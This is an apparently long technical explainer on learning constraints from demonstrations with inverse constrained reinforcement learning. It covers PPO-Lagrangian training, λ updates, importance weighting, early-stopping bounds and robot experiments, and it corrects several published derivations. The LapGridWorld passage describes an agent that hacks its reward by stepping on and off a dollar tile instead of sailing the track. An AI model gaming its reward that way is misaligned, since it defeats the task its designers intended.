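LapGridWorld is a track on an 11-by-11 grid, and Ant is a simulated four-legged robot. The policy networks have two hidden layers of 64 units each in all three environments. The HalfCheetah's state has 18 dimensions and its actions have 6. A constraint network that took all 24 numbers as input would have 521 weights, while the ten demonstrations contain 10,000 state-action pairs.

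Those pairs hold less independent information than their number suggests, since consecutive steps of a running robot are very similar. A small network is less likely to overfit them because it learns simple boundaries. A simple boundary suits a constraint such as a wall across the robot's path, which needs only one cutoff on position. It would be less suitable for a complex constraint, such as one that depends on how several joints move together.

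The earlier version of the paper used quite different settings. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units for the grid worlds and a single layer of 10 for HalfCheetah, and the learning rates were 0.001 or 0.005. In both versions, the settings were chosen separately for each environment. Someone applying the method to a new robot would have to make similar choices without a known true constraint to check them against.

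The sigmoid also affects how fast the network's output can change. If u is the sigmoid's input, the slope of log ζ with respect to u is 1 − ζ. The slope is nearly zero when ζ is near 1, which marks a pair as allowed, so training is slow to start correcting a wrongly allowed pair. When ζ is near 0, which marks a pair as forbidden, the slope is close to 1 and a single expert visit produces a strong correction. This is another reason why demonstrations are the best protection for safe behaviour.

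### Where the derivation and the practice part

Like the discrete method, the derivation applies only to deterministic environments and hard constraints on single state-action pairs. As a next step, Anwar and colleagues suggest learning constraints from recorded data alone, for systems such as industrial plants where even a basic simulator is hard to build. The current method cannot do this because it has to run a policy to compute the second half of its gradient.

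Randomness may be less of a problem for the sampled gradient than for the formula. The formula overvalues the even-odds gamble on 10 or 0, but PPO maximizes average reward, so a well-trained policy would avoid the gamble if a better option existed. The gamble would then appear in neither the policy's trajectories nor the expert's, and the update would not lead to forbidding it. But in that case the update is no longer the gradient of the likelihood as written.

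The same is true in deterministic environments, because the policy's trajectories are not drawn from P_θ. That distribution weights each trajectory by exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ), so it includes mediocre trajectories as well as good ones. To reproduce it, the policy step needs a bonus for entropy (randomness of behaviour) with weight 1/β. The final version of the paper lists this weight as zero in every environment, which corresponds to an expert who optimizes perfectly.

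In the three-route world with ζ = 0.5 everywhere, an optimal policy trained without the bonus would always take the fast route. The gradients for the fast, middle and slow routes would be −1, +1 and 0 instead of −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. Once the network had ruled out the fast route, the policy would always take the middle one, as the expert does, and every gradient would be zero. The slow route would therefore keep its initial score.

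In this case, departing from the maximum entropy model removes the pressure to forbid a safe but inferior route. Real policies still sometimes take such routes, because they keep some randomness in their actions and are rarely fully trained. How often they do so now depends on the details of PPO's training, and no longer on a stated assumption about how well the expert optimizes.

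## 2021: Retraining the policy with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier

The constraint network's gradient requires trajectories from P_θ, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ). The policy step generates trajectories with constrained reinforcement learning, which researchers developed to find one good policy within a set limit on constraint violations. The resulting distribution differs somewhat from P_θ.

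### The objective

Under a hard constraint, the policy would have to avoid every state-action pair with a nonzero cost. The constraint network's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every pair has some cost and no policy could comply. Anwar and colleagues therefore train the policy under a soft constraint with a very small budget α. They solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ (J_c(π) − α),

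where J_c(π) is the expected total cost under the current network. The term with H(π) = −E[log π(τ)] is the entropy bonus that P_θ requires. The rest is the usual Lagrangian objective, with λ as the price of cost.

Anwar and colleagues take this scheme from Tessler and colleagues, who proved that it converges to a policy within the budget. The proof needs learning rates that shrink over time, with the rate for λ shrinking faster, so that the policy has almost adapted to each value of λ before λ changes. It also assumes that a policy is within the budget whenever small changes can no longer reduce its cost. The inverse problem does not meet these conditions. Anwar and colleagues list fixed learning rates, and the cost function changes whenever the constraint step refits the network.

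The name PPO-Lagrangian comes from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019). They tested the algorithm on 18 simulated robot tasks with known costs, allowing an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The final policies exceeded that limit by only 2.6 percent as much as ordinary PPO did, but they earned 24 percent of its reward. Some loss of reward is expected when a policy has to be safe, but on the tasks with a four-legged robot, the reward was close to zero. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms they tested struggled to learn safe walking. A policy that fails in this way would also cause errors in the constraint step.

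### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

The learner first runs the current policy in the nominal environment and records the states, actions and rewards. The simulator supplies no costs, so the learner uses the constraint network ζ to compute a cost c = 1 − ζ(s,a) for each state-action pair. The network's weights stay fixed during the policy step.

Next, the learner works out which actions turned out better or worse than usual. It uses two value functions, which are neural networks that predict the total still to come from a given state. V_r predicts the reward and V_c the cost. The surprise in reward at step t is

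δₜ = rₜ + γ V_r(sₜ₊₁) − V_r(sₜ),

which is positive if the step went better than predicted. The reward advantage adds up the surprises from that step onwards, with decreasing weights:

A_r = δₜ + (γκ) δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The number κ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights decrease. Most papers call it λ, which would be confusing here. Anwar and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and κ to 0.95, except that κ is 0.90 for the Ant's reward. The cost advantage A_c has the same formula with c and V_c in place of r and V_r, so a positive A_c means that an action had a higher cost than the policy's average in that state.

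Tessler and colleagues train a single value function on the combined reward r − λc, so its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. Separate value functions for reward and cost only need to be reweighted, which is why *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* recommends them when λ may change quickly. Anwar and colleagues also list a separate value network for cost, but its predictions still become outdated after every constraint step because the refitted constraint network assigns new costs to the same states.

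The learner then combines the two advantages:

A = A_r − λ A_c.

Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is 0.5, so PPO makes the action more likely. At λ = 2 it is −1, and PPO makes the action less likely.

The minus sign is standard, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it too. But the pseudocode in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a plus sign. With a plus sign and a positive λ, the action above would score 3.5 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 2, so raising λ would encourage violations. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the benchmark's agents learned to stay in the safe region when given the true constraint, and its companion algorithm for grid worlds subtracts λc.

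PPO's clipped update uses A in place of the ordinary advantage. It makes several passes over the recorded data in small batches. Anwar and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs in most experiments and 128 for the Ant. The learner also fits both value functions to the observed totals by reducing the squared error.

A large λ can make the policy's updates too big. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* therefore divides the objective by 1 + λ, and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the combined advantage by the same factor. At λ = 4, reward has a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8. At λ = 99, reward has a weight of only 0.01, so the policy hardly learns from it.

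### The λ update

The last part of the iteration adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − α)),

where η is the learning rate and J_c is estimated from the recorded trajectories. With λ = 1, η = 0.1, a mean cost of 0.3 and a budget of 0, the new value is

1 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0) = 1.03.

If the mean cost stayed at 0.3, λ would reach 4 after 100 updates.

The benchmark's pseudocode is unreliable here too. It minimizes λ (average cost advantage − budget), which would lower λ when the average was above the budget. Cost advantages are also the wrong quantity, because they measure actions against the policy's own average and so tend to average near zero however high the total cost is. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the usual loss, −λ (cost − budget), where cost is the mean cost of an episode. Minimizing this loss raises λ when the policy is over budget.

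The speed at which λ changes depends on how the cost of a trajectory is defined, and Anwar and colleagues' formula is ambiguous. Take a 1,000-step run in which the network outputs 0.7 at every step. The mean cost per step is 0.3, as in the example. The discounted sum of the costs is about 30, which would raise λ from 1 to 4 in a single update. The benchmark uses a third interpretation, one minus the product of the outputs, which is almost exactly 1 here and would raise λ to 1.1. The separate value network for cost suggests a sum, because such a network predicts the step-by-step costs still to come, and a product can't be split into separate costs for each step.

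Plain λ updates also tend to overshoot. While the policy is over budget, λ keeps rising, and by the time cost has come down to the budget, λ is higher than it needs to be. The policy becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* reports overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks tested, and damps them by making λ respond to the current cost and its trend as well as to the accumulated excess. Research on the problem continues, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses another controller for λ.

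The right learning rate for λ depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to be 10 times as large to have the same effect. Anwar and colleagues start λ at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 for the grid world and the HalfCheetah, and at 0.1 with a learning rate of 1 for the Ant.

### A budget and an entropy bonus of zero

Anwar and colleagues warn that no policy satisfies the constraint if the budget α is exactly zero, and say they set it "to a very small value". But their list of settings gives α as 0.0 in all five environments. Rounding probably doesn't explain this, since the same list includes learning rates as small as 0.00003.

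If the budget really was zero, λ could never fall, because every step has some cost, so J_c is always positive and every update raises λ. λ would not oscillate as it usually does, but any overshoot would be permanent. The objective would also have no finite solution for λ, because raising λ always lowers the objective further. The final value of λ would therefore depend on how long training lasts and on whether λ is reset in each policy step, which the published pseudocode does not specify.

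A rising λ does little harm at first. If a forbidden pair has a cost of 0.95 and a safe one 0.01, the policy mainly learns to avoid the forbidden pair. But a larger λ also magnifies the effect of the network's small errors. Suppose two safe ways of running earn rewards of 100 and 90, and the network assigns them total costs of 1 and 0.5. Once λ passes 20, the second has the higher penalised reward, although nothing in the demonstrations favours it. At a total cost of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, λ would go from 1 to 20 in 190 updates. A small positive budget would stop this rise once the policy's total cost fell to that budget.

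The entropy bonus is zero in these settings too, although the theory requires it to be positive. Schulman and colleagues also used no entropy bonus when they tested PPO on simulated robots, but their only aim was to maximize reward.

Even a positive entropy bonus would lead to the maximum entropy distribution over whole trajectories only if it were added to the reward at every step, so that the agent also plans for future entropy. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) does this. PPO usually adds the entropy of the action choice at each visited state to its objective instead, which does not credit an action for leading to states with more good options.

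### The distribution that the policy step produces

Anwar and colleagues include a proof that their objective yields the maximum entropy distribution they need. The first half is correct. Fix λ, write c(τ) for a trajectory's cost, and define

f(τ) = r(τ) − λ (c(τ) − α),

π_λ(τ) = exp(β f(τ)) / Z_λ,

where Z_λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence of any policy π from π_λ is

KL(π‖π_λ) = log Z_λ − β [E f(τ) + (1/β) H(π)].

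The expression in square brackets is the objective, and log Z_λ does not depend on π. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_λ, so π_λ maximizes the objective. The budget contributes the same factor to every trajectory, so it cancels out, and the probability of each trajectory under π_λ is proportional to exp(β(r(τ) − λc(τ))).

In the second half of the proof, λ has a separate value for each trajectory. If a trajectory's cost is within the budget, λ is 0, which leaves exp(βr). If the cost is over the budget, λ goes to infinity, which makes the probability zero. This gives the maximum entropy distribution with every over-budget trajectory removed. But λ is a single number that all trajectories share, and it minimizes the objective as a whole. Once the policy has adapted, the slope of the objective with respect to λ is α − J_c, so the minimum is where the average cost J_c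 equals the budget α, or at λ = 0 if the policy is under budget without a penalty.

In the three-route world, suppose β = 1 and a perfect network gives the fast route a cost of 1 and the other two a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.1, the proof implies that the policy never takes the fast route. The actual solution is λ = 2.88, at which the policy takes the fast route one time in ten, using its whole budget. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, in general, a limit on expected cost still lets individual trajectories exceed it. With this perfect network, the probability of taking the fast route approaches zero as the budget approaches zero and λ grows.

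A real network outputs values between 0 and 1, so the proof's conclusion would not be enough even if it held. The conclusion describes a distribution that excludes some trajectories and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas the gradient needs each trajectory weighted by ζ(τ). The benchmark also treats these two distributions as the same. It describes the distribution proportional to exp(r)ζ as giving zero probability to trajectories over the budget, although exp(r)ζ is never zero with a sigmoid output.

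The next table compares the distribution the gradient needs with the one the policy step produces, for a half-trained network in the three-route world. Both distributions assume an entropy bonus with β = 1.

| Route | Reward | ζ | Share the gradient needs | Policy's share at λ = 1 | Policy's share at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.495 | 0.045 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.664 | 0.405 | 0.909 |
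| Slow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

At λ = 1, the policy takes the fast route more than twice as often as it should, and the constraint step pushes ζ down too hard on that route. At λ = 5, the policy takes the fast route less than a quarter as often as it should, and the constraint step does not push ζ down hard enough. No value of λ gives the right shares, because the correct ratio of fast to middle requires λ = 2.75 and the correct ratio of slow to middle requires λ = 1.47.

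The two distributions differ because they compute different penalties from the network's output ζ. The gradient's distribution subtracts −log ζ from βr, and the policy step subtracts βλ(1 − ζ). With β = 1 and λ = 1, the penalties nearly agree when ζ is close to 1, but at ζ = 0.01 the first is 4.6 and the second is 0.99. Raising λ to 4.65 makes them agree at ζ = 0.01, but at ζ = 0.99 the policy step's penalty is then 0.047, compared with 0.010 in the gradient's distribution. Over 1,000 steps at ζ = 0.99, the penalties total about 47 and 10, respectively.

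The cost of a pair never exceeds 1, so λ also caps the penalty for any pair. At λ = 1, even a perfect network only reduces the fast route's net reward from 2 to 1, which makes it as attractive as the middle route. The policy can't match an expert who always takes the middle route until λ rises above 1. This favours a λ that keeps rising, and may partly explain why a budget of zero worked in practice.

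The two distributions agree in the limit where the network's outputs approach 0 or 1 and λ becomes large, provided the outputs on allowed trajectories approach 1 fast enough that λ times their remaining cost goes to zero. Otherwise the growing λ magnifies whatever small costs are left, as with the two ways of running. The algorithm does not coordinate how fast the outputs converge with how fast λ grows.

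The published settings set the entropy bonus to zero, which corresponds to β approaching infinity. In that limit, the gradient's distribution puts all its probability on the route with the highest reward, however low its ζ, unless ζ is exactly zero. In the table's example, that is the fast route. The policy step instead maximizes r − λ(1 − ζ), so it switches to the middle route once λ passes 1.25. The policy step gives a more sensible result here than the formula it is meant to approximate, because its objective depends on the network's output and it can settle on the expert's route.

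Despite the mismatch, the method can reproduce the expert's behaviour, because the expert's and the policy's gradient terms cancel once their visits match. The claim that the resulting ζ is the most likely constraint is less well supported, because it depends on having the right distribution throughout training.

One remedy is to train the policy directly on r + log ζ, where log ζ is the penalty that the gradient's distribution requires when β = 1. Anwar and colleagues use this reward in one of their baselines, and later work on adversarial imitation uses it again. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes the derivation instead. It starts from a policy that maximizes reward and entropy while matching the expert's behaviour to within a budget, so the multipliers are part of the model from the beginning.

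## 2021: Reusing old rollouts with importance weights and early stopping

Each time the constraint network changes, the policy from the last policy step becomes slightly outdated, because P_θ depends on the network's current weights. Retraining the policy after every update would correct this, but it would be very slow. Updating the constraint network takes little computation (HalfCheetah's has only a few hundred weights), whereas retraining the policy means running the simulator for many episodes.

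Anwar and colleagues therefore update the network several times for each policy step. They correct for the outdated policy by giving more weight to behaviour to which the new network gives higher scores, and stop updating when the old and new distributions differ too much.

### The full loop

Algorithm 1, the paper's main procedure, starts with a random policy and a random constraint network and repeats these steps:

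1. Train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian under the current network. Keep a copy of this network as ζ_old.
2. Run the policy in the nominal environment to collect M trajectories, or rollouts.
3. Compute the importance weights ω from the ratio of the current network's output, ζ_new, to ζ_old.
4. Update the network once, raising ζ on the expert's data and lowering it on the weighted rollouts.
5. Estimate the KL divergence between the old and new distributions in both directions. If either estimate exceeds its limit, return to step 1. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a total of B updates.

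The published settings are B = 10, a limit of 10 on the forward divergence (of the old distribution from the new), and a limit of 2.5 on the reverse divergence. The policy keeps its parameters from one round to the next, so each policy step continues the previous training. At the start of a round, the two constraint networks are identical and every importance weight is 1, so the weights affect only the second and later updates.

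If no round stops early, the learner trains the policy a tenth as often as it would with one update per round. In the pseudocode in the earlier version of the paper, the learner collects new rollouts before each update, but it still uses the old policy to do so. Running a policy takes much less computation than training one.

### The weight of a trajectory

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by how much more likely it is under the first. To derive the weight here, start from the new partition function and multiply and divide by ζ_old(τ):

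Z_new = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ_old(τ) · [ζ_new(τ) / ζ_old(τ)] dτ.

Apart from a factor of Z_old, the part before the brackets is the old distribution. Writing ω(τ) for the ratio in brackets and E_old for an average over old rollouts gives

Z_new = Z_old · E_old[ω(τ)].

The average weight, ω̄, is therefore Z_new/Z_old. Differentiating log Z_new yields

∇log Z_new = E_old[ω(τ) ∇log ζ_new(τ)] / ω̄.

The reward cancels out of the importance weight because both distributions use the same reward, so the learner needs only the outputs of the two networks along each rollout.

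Suppose the old network gave every route in the three-route world a score of 0.5. A few updates have since lowered the fast route's score to 0.25 and raised the middle route's to 0.75.

| Route | ζ_old | ζ_new | ω | Share before weighting | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.421 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.245 | 0.465 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.114 |

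The average weight is 0.79. Multiplying each old share by ω and dividing by 0.79 gives exactly the shares that the maximum entropy model predicts for the new network, without retraining.

This works only if the old rollouts came from the old model distribution, which the policy step only approximates. The weights do not correct that mismatch, because they all equal 1 just after a policy step, however far the policy is from P_θ. A more general weight, exp(β r(τ)) ζ_new(τ) / π(τ), would correct it, where π(τ) is the trajectory's actual probability under the policy. Anwar and colleagues use this form in their derivation before replacing π(τ) with the model's formula. But the general weight requires a value for β, and the weights would probably vary even more.

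Importance weighting also cannot supply trajectories that the old policy never produced. If the old constraint network wrongly forbade the upper bridge and training on the expert's data has since corrected the error, the new distribution includes routes over that bridge. The old rollouts may contain no such routes, in which case the policy must be retrained to produce them.

### From trajectories to single steps

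The trajectory weight is a product of one ratio per step, which causes trouble in long episodes. Take two HalfCheetah rollouts of 1,000 steps. Along one, the new network's output is 1 percent higher than the old network's at every step, and along the other it is 1 percent lower. The trajectory weights are

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

The first rollout counts almost 500 million times as much as the second. In a batch of twenty, one such rollout could determine the whole update, and a different batch could give a very different gradient. The weighted average is correct given enough rollouts, but it needs far more than a learner could collect.

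The published version therefore weights each state-action pair by its own ratio,

ω(s,a) = ζ_new(s,a) / ζ_old(s,a).

In the example, the pairs in the two rollouts now have weights of 1.01 and 0.99, so both rollouts contribute almost equally. This removes nearly all the variance but introduces a bias. Under the model, the new distribution should consist almost entirely of trajectories like the first one, and adding more rollouts won't correct the per-step weights. The bias may help when a difference of 1 percent is just an error in the network. PPO similarly accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, since its ratio ρ compares the probability of a single action rather than a whole trajectory.

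The derivation of the per-step weight begins with the exact gradient, written as a sum over time steps:

∇log Z_new = (Z_old/Z_new) Σₜ E_old[ω(τ) ∇log ζ_new(sₜ,aₜ)].

Anwar and colleagues then make two approximations. They treat the time steps as independent, which lets them separate the ratio at step t from the ratios at all the other steps. They also assume that Z has hardly changed, so that Z_old/Z_new is about 1. With the other steps' ratios also averaging 1, what remains is

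∇log Z_new ≈ Σₜ E_old[ω(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log ζ_new(sₜ,aₜ)].

According to the appendix, the mean weight equals 1, but by the paper's formula the mean trajectory weight is Z_new/Z_old, which is 1 only if Z has not changed.

Z is very sensitive to the network's output. Over 1,000 steps, lowering the output by 0.1 percent everywhere reduces Z to 37 percent of its old value. Anwar and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to early stopping, but when rollouts have equal length, a KL divergence does not detect a uniform change like this because P_θ stays the same.

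Fortunately, the formula does not depend on Z as heavily as the derivation suggests. If the steps really were independent, the mean weight of a trajectory would be the product of the mean weights of its steps. All of those factors except the one for step t would then cancel against Z_old/Z_new, leaving

∇log Z_new = Σₜ E_old[ω(sₜ,aₜ) ∇log ζ_new(sₜ,aₜ)] / E_old[ω(sₜ,aₜ)].

This version needs no assumption about Z. It differs from the published one only in dividing by the mean weight at each step. That mean is 0.999 in the example, so omitting the division causes an error of 0.1 percent. The division is worth doing after a larger change. If the network lowers its output by 10 percent on all the visited pairs, the published formula needlessly weakens the downward push on the policy's data by 10 percent.

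The independence assumption is more harmful, because a robot's position at one step largely determines its position at the next. Suppose half of the old rollouts cross the lower bridge and half the upper, each spending one step on the bridge, and the network then lowers only the lower bridge's score, from 0.5 to 0.05. The trajectory weights are 0.1 for the lower route and 1 for the upper, so the lower route's share falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. That reduction applies to the whole route, including the path to the bridge, since an agent that avoids the bridge has no reason to take that path.

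Per-step weights reduce only the weight of the state-action pair on the bridge. The path leading up to it keeps a weight of 1 and a share of 50 percent. The path is safe, but the expert never takes it, so the constraint step keeps lowering ζ there more than five times as strongly as it should. This can make the constraint over-conservative until the next policy step, when the retrained policy stops using the path.

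*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returns to whole-trajectory weights. It scores each trajectory by comparing it with the expert's, so the weight is a ratio of two scores instead of a product of 1,000 ratios. It averages the weighted gradients without dividing by the mean weight, so it still relies on Z being nearly constant.

### Two tests for stopping early

Importance weights become unreliable when the old and new distributions overlap little. Anwar and colleagues detect this with the KL divergence, which they measure in both directions because it is asymmetric. Under the maximum entropy model, the learner can compute both divergences from the trajectory weights.

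For the forward divergence, take the average over old rollouts of the log of the old probability divided by the new one. The rewards cancel again, which leaves

KL(old‖new) = E_old[log(ζ_old(τ)/ζ_new(τ))] + log(Z_new/Z_old)

= log ω̄ − E_old[log ω(τ)].

This is the log of the mean weight minus the mean of the log weights. It is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they spread out. The reverse divergence averages over the new distribution, which the weights allow the learner to do with old rollouts:

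KL(new‖old) = E_old[ω(τ) log ω(τ)] / ω̄ − log ω̄.

Anwar and colleagues do not compute these values. They use what they present as upper bounds:

KL(old‖new) ≤ 2 log ω̄,

KL(new‖old) ≤ E_old[(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

A small example shows that the forward bound is wrong. Suppose the old distribution makes two trajectories equally likely, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The mean weight is 1, so its logarithm is 0.

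| Divergence | True value | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, KL(old‖new) | 0.144 | 0 |
| Reverse, KL(new‖old) | 0.131 | 0.275 |

The forward bound is zero even though the probabilities have changed from 50–50 to 75–25. The bound is negative whenever the mean weight is below 1, although a KL divergence can't be negative. The mean weight will be below 1 if the network has mostly lowered its scores on the policy's rollouts.

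The mistake is an inverted ratio. The forward divergence contains the average of log(ζ_old/ζ_new), or log(1/ω), but the derivation uses the average of log ω. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, then gives a second log ω̄. With the correct ratio, the same argument gives the valid bound log E_old[1/ω] + log ω̄, which is 0.288 in the example.

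The published forward test therefore measures only the change in Z, because 2 log ω̄ equals 2 log(Z_new/Z_old). With a limit of 10, it stops the updates once Z has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. It can give a false alarm, since raising every output by just over 0.5 percent along 1,000-step rollouts would exceed the limit without changing the distribution. It also cannot respond when the network is becoming stricter. It is still somewhat useful as a heuristic because it detects when the network's scores on the policy's rollouts are rising rapidly, and the per-step derivation assumes that Z does not change much.

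The reverse bound is valid, and its slack has a simple form. Expanding it gives

E_old[ω log ω] / ω̄ − E_old[log ω],

which is exactly the sum of the true forward and reverse divergences. In the example, 0.144 + 0.131 = 0.275. If this sum is below 2.5, each divergence must be below 2.5 too, so the reverse test alone keeps the forward divergence well within its own limit of 10. The faulty forward bound therefore does not let the distributions drift apart unnoticed, provided the batch has enough rollouts to estimate the reverse bound.

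### How strict the limit is

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimation requires roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. Here the target is the new distribution, so KL is the reverse KL divergence. A reverse KL of 2.5 requires e²·⁵, or about 12, rollouts, and a reverse KL of 10 requires about 22,000.

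Importance sampling starts to work at roughly twelve rollouts, and good accuracy takes many more. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, derives an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. These figures apply to whole-trajectory weights. The per-step weights in the actual update vary far less. Their main problem is bias, which more rollouts do not reduce.

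In long episodes, the limit of 2.5 allows only small changes to the network. If the ratios at different steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 percent, then over 1,000 steps the log of the trajectory weight has a standard deviation of about 1.6, and the reverse bound is about 2.5. If the differences are instead consistent along a rollout, they add up, and a spread of 0.16 percent between rollouts has the same effect. The learning rate of 0.01 for HalfCheetah is large by comparison. Adam's first update moves each weight by about the learning rate, so the 20 weights in the last layer could together shift the sigmoid's input by up to 0.2, which would change ζ by about 10 percent at an output near 0.5. Much of this change may be common to all rollouts and so cancel, but the learner may often stop well before the tenth update.

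### What the learner could compute instead

The simplest fix is to replace 2 log ω̄ with the exact forward divergence, log ω̄ − E_old[log ω]. The learner already has every number this requires, so it needs no extra simulation. It should sum the differences in log ζ along each rollout before exponentiating, because a product of 1,000 outputs near 0.5 would round to zero in single precision.

Replacing the reverse bound with the exact reverse formula would be less wise. Estimated from M rollouts, the exact formula is at most log M, which it reaches when one rollout has all the weight. With ten rollouts the maximum is 2.3, so a limit of 2.5 would never stop the updates, even when the weights had become useless. The published bound has no such maximum, because its E_old[log ω] term keeps growing in magnitude as the other rollouts' weights approach zero.

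Another option is the effective sample size,

(Σ ω)² / Σ ω²,

which is M when all weights are equal and 1 when a single rollout dominates. In the example with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, two rollouts count as 1.6. A rule such as "stop when fewer than half the rollouts count" would be easier to interpret than a limit on a divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects this measure to the chi-square divergence, which depends on the average squared weight, and shows that importance sampling is accurate when the number of samples is much larger than that average (with the weights scaled to a mean of 1).

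*Beyond exponential tilting* explains that rare, very large weights dominate a chi-square analysis, while the KL divergence reduces their influence by averaging logarithms. The chi-square divergence's sensitivity to one dominant rollout is an advantage when deciding when to stop. But no measure calculated from the old rollouts can detect a route that they do not contain. If every sampled trajectory has the same weight, the effective sample size is M and both divergences are zero, even if the new network allows a much better route that the old policy never tried.

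### The ablations

The earlier version of the paper used whole-trajectory weights and had no early stopping. For that version, Anwar and colleagues ran an ablation on the two-bridge world, training with and without importance weights while varying B, the number of constraint updates per policy step. Without weights, training with more than one update either failed, usually because the calculations produced undefined numbers, or ended with a low reward. With weights, using more than one update made training converge faster.

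The gradient plausibly explains the failures. Without weights, every update pushes ζ lower for a state-action pair that appears only in the policy's rollouts. The gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input does not shrink as ζ approaches zero, so log ζ can keep falling without limit until the next policy step. With weights, rollouts through that pair count for less as their scores fall, provided the batch also contains rollouts that avoid it. This partly reproduces the effect of retraining the policy, which would then stop visiting the pair.

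For the 2021 version, Anwar and colleagues moved the ablation to HalfCheetah, a harder test because of its long rollouts. They switched importance sampling and early stopping on and off separately, tried different numbers of constraint updates, and averaged over five random seeds. They reported learning curves with a brief written assessment, and kept both techniques in the final algorithm. They did not give final scores for each combination, so the curves are weak evidence of how much each technique contributes.

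At B = 1, neither technique affects the update, because all the weights are 1 and there are no further updates to cancel. With early stopping on, B is only the maximum number of updates, so a run with B = 20 that usually stops after three is almost the same as a run with B = 3. Comparing runs with and without early stopping at equal B therefore mixes the benefit of a well-timed stop with the effect of making fewer updates. Recording how many updates each run made, and running a version with that number fixed in advance, would separate the two effects.

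## 2021: First results on simulated robots and transfer to new robots

Anwar and colleagues ran the full algorithm on a small grid world and on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. They tested whether a policy trained with the learned constraint would match the expert, and whether the constraint would still work for a different robot. A simpler baseline matched the expert just as well, so the transfer experiments are the main evidence for the method.

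### The training environments

LapGridWorld tests for reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. The agent should sail clockwise around a track. It can move only clockwise or anticlockwise, and it earns 3 points each time it lands on a tile marked with a dollar. An agent trained on this reward steps on and off a single dollar tile, earning 3 points every second move, or about 300 points in a 200-step episode. The expert sails around the track as intended and earns less. For scoring, Anwar and colleagues replace the tile reward with 12 points per completed lap and count every attempt to move anticlockwise as a violation.

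The reward on this track describes the task poorly, and the method represents the difference between the reward and the intended task as a ban on moving anticlockwise, even though nothing on the track is dangerous. A constraint that only makes up for a faulty reward is usually an error, but here it is what the designer needs, because an agent that can only move clockwise has to sail around the track to reach the next dollar tile.

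The constraint network must use both the state and the action here, because the expert and the cheating agent visit the same tiles. A single demonstration was enough because the expert always moves clockwise and can pass every tile several times in 200 steps, which covers all the safe behaviour.

The two robots have much larger state spaces but a simpler constraint. HalfCheetah has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, while Ant has 113 and 8. Both robots start near x = 0, where x is position along one axis, and are forbidden from going below x = −3. The standard versions of HalfCheetah and Ant have 17 and 111 state dimensions, which leave out horizontal position. It had to be added because the network could not represent a limit on x without it.

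Anwar and colleagues also changed the reward. The standard version rewards moving forwards, so an agent would run away from the forbidden region and its behaviour would reveal nothing about that region. Their version rewards distance in either direction. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses these environments, HalfCheetah's body makes it easier to run in the forbidden direction. The expert therefore gives up reward by running forwards, just as it did by taking the upper bridge.

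Ant's avoidance of the region is weaker evidence than HalfCheetah's, because Ant can walk in any direction on a plane. If it walked straight in a random direction, it would enter the region only about half the time.

The experts were simulated agents trained with the true constraint. They supplied ten rollouts for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

Anwar and colleagues report the reward that the policy collects in the true environment, where the constraint is enforced, and the average number of violations per rollout in the nominal environment, where the agent can violate the constraint. They averaged the results over five or ten random seeds.

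### Baselines and training results

One baseline trains the network as a binary classifier, using the usual classification loss to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. It does not use the likelihood of the demonstrations.

The other baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to recognize the expert's behaviour while a policy earns reward for behaviour that the classifier mistakes for it. Ordinary GAIL has no known reward. The variant adds the classifier's verdict to the known one, so the policy maximizes

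r(s,a) + log ζ(s,a).

There is no multiplier λ to adjust, so the network's output alone sets the size of the penalty. For example, if a forbidden step earned a reward of 4, ζ would have to fall below 0.018 to cancel it.

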